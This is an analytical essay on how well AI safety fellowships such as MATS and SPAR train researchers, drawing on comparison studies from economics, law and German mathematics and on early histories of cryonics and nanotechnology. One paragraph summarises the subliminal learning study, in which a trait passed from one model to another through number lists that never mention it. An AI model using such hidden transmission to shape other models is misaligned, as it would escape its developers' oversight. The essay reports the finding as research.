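At MATS, each mentor or small group of mentors leads a "stream" with a shared research agenda. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, applicants first wrote about their background and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced on the empirical track took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding test, and then ranked the streams they wanted to join. Mentors ranked the applicants, often after an interview or a trial task. MATS combines the two sets of rankings to make offers. Unlike most new doctoral students, fellows can therefore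 count on starting with both a mentor who chose them and a topic they had some say in.

The MATS fellowship usually lasts 12 weeks, although the autumn 2026 cohort lasted ten. Fellows work full-time in Berkeley or London, or occasionally remotely, and MATS pays for their housing and meals. They settle on a project with their mentor in the first weeks. In past cohorts, fellows then wrote a research plan and finished by presenting a poster to other AI safety researchers.

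Some mentors give fellows much more time than others, so MATS also employs research managers. They meet most fellows and mentors every week, help with stalled projects and keep the work on schedule, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS deliberately kept an earlier version of this service separate from the mentors, who also evaluate the fellows. A fellow who has lost confidence in a project may not want to admit it to the person whose recommendation they need. In summer 2023, 49 of 60 fellows used the service at least once. MATS reported that they valued it at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a minority seem to have benefited far more than the rest.

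After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the research plan and poster. About 75% of fellows continue. MATS (2026) estimates that extensions make up around 60% of all time spent in the programme. Most fellows therefore have an apprenticeship of nine to 15 months, which is much shorter than a doctorate but long enough to abandon a first idea and finish a second.

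### What MATS alumni do afterwards

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers.

The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, and 56 of them said they worked on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, since alumni who have left the field are less likely to reply. The share in a job or internship could be as low as 22%. Independent work is weaker evidence of a research career, because it can mean a funded project with regular collaborators or a few months of unpaid effort between job applications.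 One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

Employment is also only part of being a productive researcher. Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published some alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Asked about the programme's effect, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Only 8% said that MATS had made the publication much better. "Possibly" covers a wide range of beliefs, and few people can say with confidence what they would have written without the programme.

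The replies offer some support for apprenticeship itself. Among alumni, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, but 82% said the same of the other fellows. One said mentorship helped them absorb "the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", and added that other contact with experienced people had the same benefit. Another thought they had learned about the field by osmosis from seminars, peers and conversations at parties. MATS found that the least useful mentors generally had little time or little experience of mentoring.

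Later figures cover more people but are less detailed. When MATS opened applications for summer 2026, it reported that it had supported 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. The 80% covers only alumni who graduated before 2025, not all 446 fellows, according to a recruitment message from the same round by Dhan, who worked in operations at MATS.

By November 2026, 75% of alumni from before 2026 were working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The small fall from the earlier figure may only reflect the addition of newer alumni, who had had less time to find a job. MATS doesn't give a response rate for either figure or say whether it counts people on its own funded extension as working in the field. About 75% of fellows take the extension, so this could make a noticeable difference for recent cohorts.

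The publication record is more useful for judging research. By the same date, fellows had helped to write more than 215 publications, with over 17,000 citations. MATS reports an h-index of 59, which means that 59 of these publications each have at least 59 citations. Other researchers therefore pay attention to a good part of the work, more than a quarter of the total. But well-known mentors co-wrote many of the papers and would attract citations anyway, and the total comes to roughly one paper for every three participants.

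Averages may not capture most of the benefit. After the summer of 2023, MATS staff thought it plausible that between one and five fellows accounted for most of a cohort's impact. Several alumni have founded research organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, said in the 2024 survey that something like their research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. If one such organisation matters more than 20 ordinary careers, an employment rate of 75% or 80% is not very informative.

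MATS may also help people find work without making them better at research. Its interviewees said that when they hire, they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. A fellowship gives a mentor several months to form an opinion and pass it on. This helps employers find good people who didn't attend a famous university. But the employment figures would look much the same if MATS taught its fellows nothing and only identified the best of them. The interviewees also complained that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision, which is a good argument for the extension.

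### SPAR and the companies' fellowships

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a lighter kind of apprenticeship. It is part-time and remote and lasts about three months, so a student or an engineer can try research without moving to Berkeley or leaving a job. The Anthropic Fellows Program, by contrast, pays people to work full-time with the company's researchers. The table combines details of the other main programmes with acceptance rates that Larkin repeats from a guide published in May 2026.

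| Programme | Length | Format | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | About 3 months | Part-time, remote | About 20% (typical for this format) |
| ERA | 10 weeks | In person, Cambridge | 3–10% (typical for selective full-time programmes) |
| MATS | 12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for most | Full-time, mainly Berkeley and London | 3–10% (as above) |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Small teams, London | 3–10% (as above) |
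| Astra | 5 months | In person, Berkeley | 3–10% (as above) |
| Anthropic Fellows | About 4 months | Full-time | About 1.6% |

SPAR and the first phase of MATS are similar in length, but MATS fellows do much more research. Someone who gives SPAR ten hours a week for 12 weeks spends 120 hours on research. A MATS fellow working 40 hours a week reaches that total in three weeks, and about 480 hours by the end of the first phase. A part-time project can teach someone how to run an experiment and whether they enjoy it, but it leaves much less time to choose a bad problem, notice the mistake and start again.

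Anthropic accepted about 32 of a little over 2,000 applications, or 1.6%. Such a selective programme should produce good research even if it teaches little, and it has. As Anthropic fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le led the work on "subliminal learning", published in 2025. They gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, though the lists never mentioned owls. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. Other researchers have taken this result seriously because companies often train models on the output of other models.

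Some safety work is possible only with access to a frontier model and the code around it, and fellows in the company programmes can learn from people who do that work every day. But the company chooses the mentors and sees the best fellows first. This may be an efficient way to hire, though it is less helpful to a university or a government that also needs alignment researchers.

Research output is difficult to compare across programmes. LASR Labs puts fellows in small teams and aims for a publication from the start, so several people may share one paper. A SPAR participant may contribute a few experiments to a project that continues after they leave. Counting papers per person would also favour programmes that admit people who already know how to write them.

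### Do apprentices copy their mentors' agendas?

Newcomers who learn judgement from a mentor may also pick up the mentor's blind spots. Kaiser found that diagrams by students at Cornell grew more alike, and less like those drawn by students at Columbia, Rochester or Chicago. Teachers had adapted the method to their own purposes, and their students learned the adapted version.

A whole generation of physicists went on using the diagrams to study nuclear particles, where the original reason for them no longer held. Each extra exchange multiplies a term by about 1/137 for electrons, but by somewhere between 7 and 57 for the particles in an atomic nucleus, according to experiments. In the nuclear case, the terms that a physicist leaves out are therefore bigger than the ones that remain. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951 not to believe such calculations, yet more than half of the diagram articles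 in the *Physical Review* up to 1954 were about nuclear topics. The physicist Philip Anderson later asked whether he and his colleagues had been "brainwashed by Feynman".

Alignment has some of the conditions for a similar mistake. Mentors usually propose the projects, and a fellow who wants an extension needs the mentor's endorsement. MATS reports that 52% of presentations at the end of its winter 2023–24 programme featured interpretability. That may have been a good use of people, but it also reflected which mentors were available and which applicants they preferred. A reader of MATS's report worried that the programme was moving too slowly towards policy work, and that its mentors and selection process produced fellows who disproportionately wanted to join the large AI companies.

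Most of the organisations that MATS interviewed wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda. MATS thought the field might gain more from people who set new agendas, and a majority of the technical organisations expected to value such people more within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. A programme that judges itself by how many alumni get jobs has an incentive to train people for the agendas employers are hiring for now.

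But a newcomer has to begin with some problem, and one that an experienced person has thought about is usually better than one the newcomer invents in the first week. The newcomer can also leave the mentor's problem later. Ma and colleagues found that the most successful students studied original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. The students of future prizewinners were also more likely to pioneer topics of their own. A good mentor can evidently teach students how to choose a problem without choosing it for them. Most of those students had years of doctoral training, though, and a 12-week project leaves little room for independence.

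The history of the diagrams is less discouraging than Anderson's remark suggests. Students in different places learned different versions, so physics did not settle on one. Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley tried to use the diagrams to replace the theory they came from. In 1973, David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered a property of the strong nuclear force that finally gave physicists a sound way to apply the diagrams to it. Some of the earlier effort was wasted, but it helped that many people already knew how to use them.

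The risk therefore seems to depend more on the range of mentors than on apprenticeship itself. A hundred mentors with 30 different agendas will train a varied group even if every fellow copies faithfully, but a hundred mentors from four companies probably won't. MATS has widened its range to seven tracks, including theory, policy and biosecurity. It has also begun a salaried residency in which up to 30 researchers a year pursue their own long-term agendas for six to 24 months. This would suit someone who has learned the craft on a mentor's problem and now wants to work on a different one. Salaries start at $155,000, so the residency can serve only a small share of those who finish a fellowship.

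MATS could find out fairly easily how much fellows copy their mentors. It knows each fellow's mentor and stream, and it could compare the fellow's first paper with what they publish two or three years later. If most alumni are still extending their mentor's agenda by then, programmes should recruit mentors with less popular ideas, even if those mentors' fellows take longer to find jobs.

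## Separating the effect of training from the effect of selection

High employment among MATS alumni may reflect whom the programme admits as much as what it teaches. MATS reports that roughly 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 cohort, and a cohort has about 120 places. Some of those admitted would have become researchers anyway, and that part of the group's later success is the selection effect. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what the fellows went on to do and what they would have done without the fellowship. Nobody can observe the latter, so an evaluator has to estimate it from people who didn't do the fellowship but were otherwise as similar as possible.

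Suppose a fellowship spends $50,000 on each of 100 fellows, and 80 of them enter the field. The organisers then trace 100 equally strong applicants they rejected and find that 60 of them entered it too. These numbers are invented, and no alignment programme has measured the rate for rejected applicants like these. In this example, the fellowship added 20 people to the field, an effect of 20 percentage points. Its total cost of $5 million works out to $62,500 per fellow who entered the field, but $250,000 per person added.

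The cost per added researcher depends heavily on how many of the rejected applicants entered the field. If 75 of them had, each added researcher would have cost $1 million. If only 20 had, the cost would have been about $83,000. A funder who knows the exact 80% figure but nothing about the rejected applicants can't tell which cost applies.

People who write about alignment training know about this problem and sometimes guess how much the training mattered. 80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot's courses made each of its nearly 1,000 alumni in the field about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Assuming 2% would give about 20 careers, and assuming 50% would give about 500.

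Besides affecting whether people enter the field, a programme may bring them into research a year earlier or make them better at it. Measuring either effect still requires a comparison, and the best comparisons come from outside alignment.

### A randomised workshop for economists

In 2004 a committee of the American Economic Association began running CeMENT, a two-day mentoring workshop for women in junior research posts. Participants sat in groups of four or five with one or two senior economists from their own area, and each group spent about an hour on every member's draft paper or grant proposal. The workshop also had panels on publishing, grants, teaching and how universities decide on tenure (a permanent post).

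The committee had more applicants than places, so it sorted them by research area and drew lots within each area. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 women who had applied to the six workshops held between 2004 and 2014. By autumn 2018, attending had raised the chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points. The sample average was 74%, which implies roughly 78% for women who attended and 67% for those who didn't.

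Without a control group, an organiser would have reported the 78%. On these figures, the cost per economist the workshop kept on the academic track was about seven times the cost per successful participant. The workshop was still a bargain, because two days of meetings cost very little.

Participants also published about 1.6 more articles before their tenure decisions, compared with an average of 7.3. They were no more likely to have tenure overall, but were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have it at one of the world's top 50 economics departments and 12 points less likely to have it at an unranked one. Differences in publications and grants account for about a third of the top-50 effect. Ginther and colleagues suggest that contacts, role models and knowing how the system works may explain some of the rest. *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther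 and Na, 2021) found that participants gained three extra co-authors before tenure and that their articles received 43 more citations.

These effects are surprisingly large for a two-day workshop, and some are uncertain. The 11-point effect could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 22 points, and Ginther and colleagues tested many outcomes, which makes it more likely that one or two passed the usual statistical threshold by luck. The publication result is more certain. It is also easier to believe if the workshop is seen as a way of introducing participants to each other, since many stayed in touch for years and kept exchanging advice.

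CeMENT measured careers and research output, the right outcomes for judging alignment training, but its participants were much further along than most people on an alignment course. They had doctorates, and nearly nine in ten had started out in academic jobs. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be a workshop for former fellows in their first research post. The trial is a good reason to try one, but it provides little evidence that two days would have the same effect on someone who has just finished a reading course.

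The trial also can't measure losses to people outside it. Top departments have a limited number of permanent posts, so some of the posts these women won would probably otherwise have gone to people who never applied to CeMENT. An alignment fellowship could likewise help its fellows get jobs without adding anyone to the field.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

A short course can also change how people with established careers do their jobs. From 1976 to 1998 the legal scholar Henry Manne's Law and Economics Center taught economics to American federal judges in an intensive two-week course. The center paid all their expenses at a beachside hotel, largely with money from business and conservative foundations. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

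Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, not by lottery. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so some judges had to wait for a later session. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) used these differences in timing to compare judges on the same court who attended in different years. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so a change in a judge's rulings is unlikely to come from a change in the cases. The comparison leaves out judges who never attended, because their rulings already differed from those of attendees and were changing in different ways.

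After the course, appeal court judges used more economics vocabulary, an increase of about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). They also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, which economists of this school often criticised. Lower court judges became about six percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

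The result on agencies is less secure than the size of the effect suggests. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes had already begun to change in the three years before they attended, although this pattern disappears with small changes to the method. Ash and colleagues accept that some judges may have signed up because they were already becoming more conservative. The effect on vocabulary doesn't have this problem, but it faded over time. It also disappears when judges who never attended are added to the comparison, probably because those judges were learning economics from other sources. The course may therefore have taught judges something that many would have learned a few years later anyway.

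There is less sign that the judges became more skilled. Later judges didn't cite their opinions more often. The course included some statistics, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg praised it for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses", but participants used no more statistical language in their opinions afterwards, and possibly used less. One earlier study found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with this kind of training, which could mean those decisions were better.

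So the Manne course is good evidence about how training affects opinions and decisions, but poor evidence about how it affects research. A judge who changes their mind can act on it in the next case. Similarly, a two-week course on alignment might persuade an engineer at an AI company to test a model for deception before release. But a student persuaded to do alignment research still has to learn how to do it and find funding.

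The Manne study can't show how people who never attended would have responded, either. Alignment courses also teach people who chose to attend, so even a well-measured effect on those people might not hold if a company sent its whole staff.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

Neither of these studies covers the years in which someone first learns to do research. The best evidence on those years comes from German mathematics in the 1920s and 1930s. Of the students who took doctorates at the ten best departments, 25% later became full professors, compared with 12% of those from other departments. But the best students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin to work with famous mathematicians, so the gap could be due to the students' ability as much as to the teaching.

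In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. A year later the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics was doing at Göttingen now that it was free of Jewish influence, and Hilbert answered that there was really none any more. Within two years of the law, the universities had lost 18% of their mathematicians. Göttingen lost ten of 17 and Berlin five of 13, while many departments lost nobody.

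In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from 33 German departments between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited work its professors had published before the dismissals. He then compared the change in students' results at departments that lost good professors with the change at departments that didn't. This comparison removes constant differences between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract talented students. Average quality rose in some departments because the professors they lost had published less than the ones who stayed.

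A one-standard-deviation fall in the quality of professors made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish the dissertation in a leading journal (24% of all students did), 10 points less likely ever to become a full professor, and 16 points less likely to write anything that other mathematicians cited. These effects are large and may even be underestimates, because the data include only people who finished a doctorate, and some students who lost their supervisors may have given up.

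Waldinger measured the average quality of a whole department, so his results don't separate the effect of a student's own supervisor from that of the other professors who lectured to them or came to their talks. They do show that a beginner's surroundings affect their later research, not only whether they get a job. The citations cover 30 years of work after the doctorate, so of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring who became a productive researcher.

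By contrast, Waldinger (2009) found no drop in publications among professors who kept their posts. His working paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, covered physicists, chemists and mathematicians whose colleagues had been expelled, and the result held even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty. He had expected them to publish less, as most researchers would. The published version, Waldinger (2012), adds that even losing very distinguished colleagues made no difference to the output of those who remained.

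Losing a co-author of average quality did reduce a scientist's productivity, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Scientists who hadn't written with the lost colleague in the previous four years saw no drop. Many of these co-authors worked in other cities. Waldinger cites a study of modern life scientists that found a drop of 5 to 10% after a prolific co-author died.

An abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests why students and professors differed. Young researchers depend on the people at their own university because they don't yet belong to a professional network outside it, while professors can write to people in other cities.

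Buildings and equipment seem to matter less than either. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of German universities. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted, while losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. This is consistent with the finding on colleagues, because a department that loses good scientists loses the papers they would have written, even if the remaining scientists publish as much as before.

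Alignment fellows resemble the students more than the professors, so the German evidence supports placing newcomers with the strongest researchers available. It gives less support for paying established researchers to share an office, unless they work together. The comparison is limited, though, because these students spent about three years on a dissertation after four or five years of courses, while a fellowship lasts a few months. The studies also don't show how much beginners learn from one another, because the colleagues who turned out not to matter were professors. MATS alumni valued learning from one another even more than the mentoring.

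### What alignment programmes know about their own effects

No alignment programme has anything comparable. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* found that none of the 17 programmes it audited had published a randomised trial, a matched control group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Programmes that mention a counterfactual estimate it by asking participants. The audit puts spending on such programmes at at least $70 million so far. It adds that Kairos, which runs SPAR, raised $50 million partly on what Kairos called a "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people.

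The most widely cited evidence is the Coefficient Giving survey behind 80,000 Hours' figure of over 60%. According to Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's team for this area, the team asked 329 people in 2023 to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding.

Few of them named a training programme. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours. Only six people named MATS and five named the online course that became BlueDot's, although both were much smaller then. The survey also covered policy staff, organisers and other people working on global catastrophic risks, not just alignment researchers. The 60% is therefore mainly evidence about how people first hear of the field and decide to join it.

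The survey is also weak evidence of cause because it left out people who had turned to other careers. Eighty-two respondents credited a university group, but nobody knows how many students went to the same meetings and then chose other careers. Bergal concludes that simple interventions "reliably influence" careers, but without data on those students, the survey supports only the claim that they sometimes do.

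Another difficulty is that several programmes can claim credit for the same person. Bergal gives the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who was given a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He later began a doctorate in machine learning, received a grant to do safety research on the side, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. If Hobbhahn needed the book, the grant and MATS, then the people behind each can truthfully say that Apollo wouldn't exist without them. A funder that adds up its grantees' claims will count Apollo three times.

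This double counting may be common. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found that more than 10% of fellows went on to a second fellowship. About 80% of the alumni in that dataset still worked in AI safety, but Clay was still looking for collaborators to study how many would have done so without a fellowship.

Before its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its fellows what they would have done otherwise. Of these, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they might have done alignment research with one, and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% expected that they might do alignment research anyway. These answers cover only one winter, and people are bad at predicting what they would have done. Still, they suggest that the share who would have done alignment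 research without MATS, which is the right baseline for comparison, is well above zero.

MATS's most recent alumni survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that they were disproportionately engaged and successful, and that their opinions of how the programme affected them are not a controlled estimate of its effect. Other programmes that publish similar surveys would do well to include the same warning.

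### What admissions tests predict

If a programme admitted people almost at random, there would be little selection effect, and a high success rate among its alumni would be much easier to interpret. So it matters how well admissions tests predict later research.

Most of the evidence is about more immediate outcomes, such as how mentors rank applicants. MATS scored applicants to its summer 2026 cohort on their previous involvement in AI safety, such as courses and research programmes. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the highest-scoring fifth as people they would take, compared with 3.8% in the lowest. The score is evidently related to something mentors want. But mentors may prefer applicants with a familiar background, and they rank applicants before fellows do any research at MATS.

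Different selection methods also choose different people. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and mentors for MATS, runs his own selection process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 applicants connected with that process. Mentors ranked five of the nine who had passed the second stage of MATS's central process (56%) and eight of the fourteen who had failed it (57%), even though those fourteen had scored clearly below the cutoff.

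With only 23 people, this proves little, and MATS doesn't know whether Nanda can see something that its central score doesn't measure, or whether the score measures something that he overlooks. Three years of published research from both groups would help to settle the question. MATS is better placed than anyone to find out, because it has application data from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations and alumni publications.

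BlueDot Impact compared its admissions ratings with what participants did on its March 2024 course. Of the applicants it had rated "strong yes", 28% became highly engaged, compared with 30% of the others it admitted. BlueDot suspected that the top-rated people were keener but also busier, and that some were already doing similar work in their jobs. It had also been unsure about admitting many of the participants who turned out to be strong.

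The ratings may still have been useful, because BlueDot could only compare people it had let in. If a basketball team accepts only players over two metres tall, height will hardly predict who scores most within the team, though it would have predicted a great deal among everyone who tried out. To learn how well an admissions test predicts performance, a programme needs to follow some of the people who did badly on it.

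BlueDot's result suggests that programmes can't reliably distinguish between applicants near the admission cutoff. They lose very little by choosing among these applicants at random.

### A lottery for borderline applicants

A programme could admit its clear favourites, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the people in between. Only luck would decide who in this middle group got a place, so any later difference between winners and losers beyond what chance would produce would be the effect of getting a place. Applicants as a group would lose nothing, because the number of places would stay the same. Programmes already have to turn many people away, as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that far more apply than can be accepted.

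Mentors at MATS choose their own fellows, so a lottery there would have to respect their choices. A mentor who can't decide between two applicants for the last place could name both and let MATS toss a coin. This resembles CeMENT's draw within each research area, and it ensures that winners and losers want to work on similar problems. If 40 of the roughly 100 mentors in each cohort agreed, every cohort would add 40 winners and 40 losers.

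How long this would take depends on the size of the effect. If 80% of winners and 60% of losers were in the field three years later, as in the invented example, an evaluator would need a little over 80 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Two cohorts would almost be enough. Detecting a ten-point effect, 70% against 60%, would take more than 350 people in each group, or about nine cohorts, so programmes would have to pool their results. CeMENT took ten years to recruit its 365 participants, though it held a workshop only every other year.

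The evaluator should look at research as well as jobs, and have each person's papers judged by researchers who don't know who won the draw. Fewer people would pass this test than find jobs, since even the early phage courses had a rate of only about 23%. To detect a fellowship doubling the share of productive researchers from 10% to 20%, the trial would need about 200 people in each group. The evaluator should also record when each person began doing research, since a programme that only speeds people up by a year could otherwise appear to have no effect.

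Tracing people need not be hard. Ginther and colleagues used university websites, LinkedIn and publication databases, and lost track of only seven of their 365 economists. By comparison, fewer than half of MATS alumni answered its 2024 questionnaire. Programmes would need applicants' permission to look them up later, and could ask for it on the application form.

Some losers would reapply and get in, as 28 of the 163 women in CeMENT's control group did. Moving them into the treatment group would bias the comparison, because people who reapply are probably more determined than those who don't. Ginther and colleagues instead kept everyone in their original group and adjusted the estimate for the number who had switched. Other losers would join a different fellowship. The trial would then measure how much more a place at MATS helps than a place at, say, LASR Labs. This is useful to someone deciding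 whether to fund MATS, but a small difference wouldn't prove that fellowships in general are ineffective.

Programmes that don't want to run a lottery have weaker options. They could compare the people they narrowly rejected in 2023 with those they narrowly accepted, since three years have already passed. The accepted group was probably slightly better to begin with, so the comparison would tend to overstate the programme's effect. Finding almost no difference would therefore be quite informative. A programme with several cohorts a year could also make some successful applicants wait for the next one, roughly as happened with Manne's judges. But those who wait soon receive the same training, so this can measure only its effect over the first few months.

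Funders would learn little from any of these methods about the few fellows who may account for most of a cohort's impact. A mentor is unlikely to let chance decide whether to accept someone who looks exceptional. Even if a few such people entered the draw, one more founder among the winners than among the losers could easily be luck. A funder who mainly hopes to produce another organization like Apollo will still have to rely on histories like Hobbhahn's, and should ask the people in them which steps they could have done without.

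## Fields that gained supporters faster than researchers

The new fields with well-known histories are mostly the ones that succeeded. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a 2017 report by Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also examines two that had stayed small for decades. Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine will revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a plan to build almost anything atom by atom with tiny machines. Both had committed supporters and plenty of press coverage, but few scientists worked on either.

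Muehlhauser suggests that these fields went wrong in three steps. Advocates first wrote for the general public, before doing much technical work. Scientists in neighbouring disciplines resented seeing an unproven idea get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money. The advocates added to the resentment by speaking dismissively of those disciplines. Finally, the scientists shut the advocates out, which cut the new fields off from the people and grants they most needed.

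He is very unsure how much any of this mattered. Reviving the frozen dead and building with molecular machines may be infeasible, which would explain the lack of scientists even if there had been no quarrel. More detailed histories support some steps in his account better than others.

### Cryonics

Cryonics began with publicity. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) uses the movement's own archives to trace it to two amateurs. Robert Ettinger taught mathematics and physics at a community college, and Evan Cooper led a reading group in Washington. In 1962 each privately published a book advocating freezing the dead, unaware of the other's. By the time a commercial publisher brought out Ettinger's book in 1964, Cooper had organised a conference, founded a society and started a newsletter.

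Yet some cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, were friendly to cryonics for several years. *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) gives examples from letters and interviews. Arthur Rowe, later one of the sternest critics of cryonics, gave practical advice by telephone during a freezing in 1968. Armand Karow accepted research money from a cryonics society and wrote a column in its newsletter for nearly two years. In March 1969, five cryobiologists still sat on the movement's scientific advisory council. Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all of them to resign.

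Mike Darwin was a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the "generals" in this conflict, so his account needs some caution. He says cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1970s and became aggressive in the mid-1980s. If he is right, Muehlhauser has the second and third steps in the wrong order, and much of the rudeness was a response to exclusion.

The exclusion is well documented. In 1982 members of the Society for Cryobiology voted overwhelmingly for a rule against cryonicists. The society's *Bylaws* (1995) still allowed the board to refuse or expel anyone who promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". The society removed the rule only in 2017. In 1985 its board also refused to publish two abstracts about cooling dogs, a subject unrelated to freezing the dead. According to Darwin, the only reason was that cryonicists had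 done and paid for the work. Darwin also says that a president of the society threatened to boycott a maker of storage vessels, but this is less certain because it comes from one anonymous manager.

A cryobiologist sympathetic to cryonics told Darwin that his own slide talk had prompted the 1982 rule. The session's chairman had invited him to give it at the society's meeting in June 1981, where about 15 people attended. The talk was technical and the audience seemed interested, but the society's officers reportedly worried about what would have happened if a journalist had been there. More technical work might not have made cryonics welcome, because cryobiologists were already struggling to explain to the public that they did something different.

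They also had a good reason to keep their distance. In 1979 a reporter discovered an abandoned cryonics crypt in Chatsworth, California, where nine bodies had thawed and decomposed. Two years later a civil court found that the man who ran it had committed fraud. Shoffstall adds that a New York society had collapsed in 1974, and none of the six people it froze is still frozen. These failures came too late to explain why the advisers had to resign in 1969 or 1970, but they probably contributed to the formal ban.

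The earlier break seems to have had more to do with selling an untested procedure than with writing popular books. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists that they would stop objecting if the movement stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead. The movement refused to stop and had little money for research. When the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman offered in 1974 to test its freezing methods, it turned him down for lack of funds. A young scientist who read Ettinger and wanted to help would have found newsletters and meetings but hardly any research to join.

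### Molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser's order of events fits nanotechnology less well. As the historian Patrick McCray points out in *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013), Eric Drexler published a technical paper on molecular engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book *Engines of Creation*. His fullest account, the highly technical book *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992.

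Drexler called his work "exploratory engineering", meaning the design of machines that obey the laws of physics but that nobody can yet build. Other people could check his calculations, but they couldn't build and improve his machines the way a phage student could repeat a measurement. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, ran conferences and awarded prizes, but Salon (2003) reported that it had done no hard research on whether his machines were feasible. The institute's president, Christine Peterson, replied, "That's not our job, or a fair criticism." Her reply was reasonable, since many useful organisations only hold meetings, but few laboratories were doing the research either.

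*Engines of Creation* did attract at least one outstanding scientist. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said the book had got him interested in nanotechnology (Engineering & Science, 2005). He then became Drexler's best-known critic. In 2003 the two men argued in print over whether "molecular assemblers" could exist. These would have to position atoms and molecules for precisely chosen reactions in almost any environment. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. A defence of Drexler in The New Atlantis (2004) argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his ideas since he set them out rigorously. This may have been true, but the lack of a refutation is not enough reason for a chemist to spend the next five years working on an idea.

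A report in MIT Technology Review provides some evidence of the dismissiveness that Muehlhauser describes. It described a talk in which an advocate of very small machines insisted that there was no real debate, because he had asked for technical criticism and found none that was sound. Nobody in the audience argued with him, but some of the researchers were clearly annoyed.

Mainstream scientists gradually pushed Drexler aside in the late 1990s and early 2000s. When President George W. Bush signed a law to fund nanotechnology in 2003, the guests behind him included an investor and a Nobel prizewinner, but not Drexler. Most of the work now called nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) describes how deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology is a political process that affects who gets funding. Although Drexler had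 made the word famous, most of the money went to people who already had laboratories. By 2013 he was calling his own programme "atomically precise manufacturing" instead.

### Bioethics

The same study cites bioethics as a case where early money worked very well. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but their main professional body made almost no authoritative statements on it from 1903 until the 1970s. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated, then raised questions that courts and officials wanted answered. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full-time.

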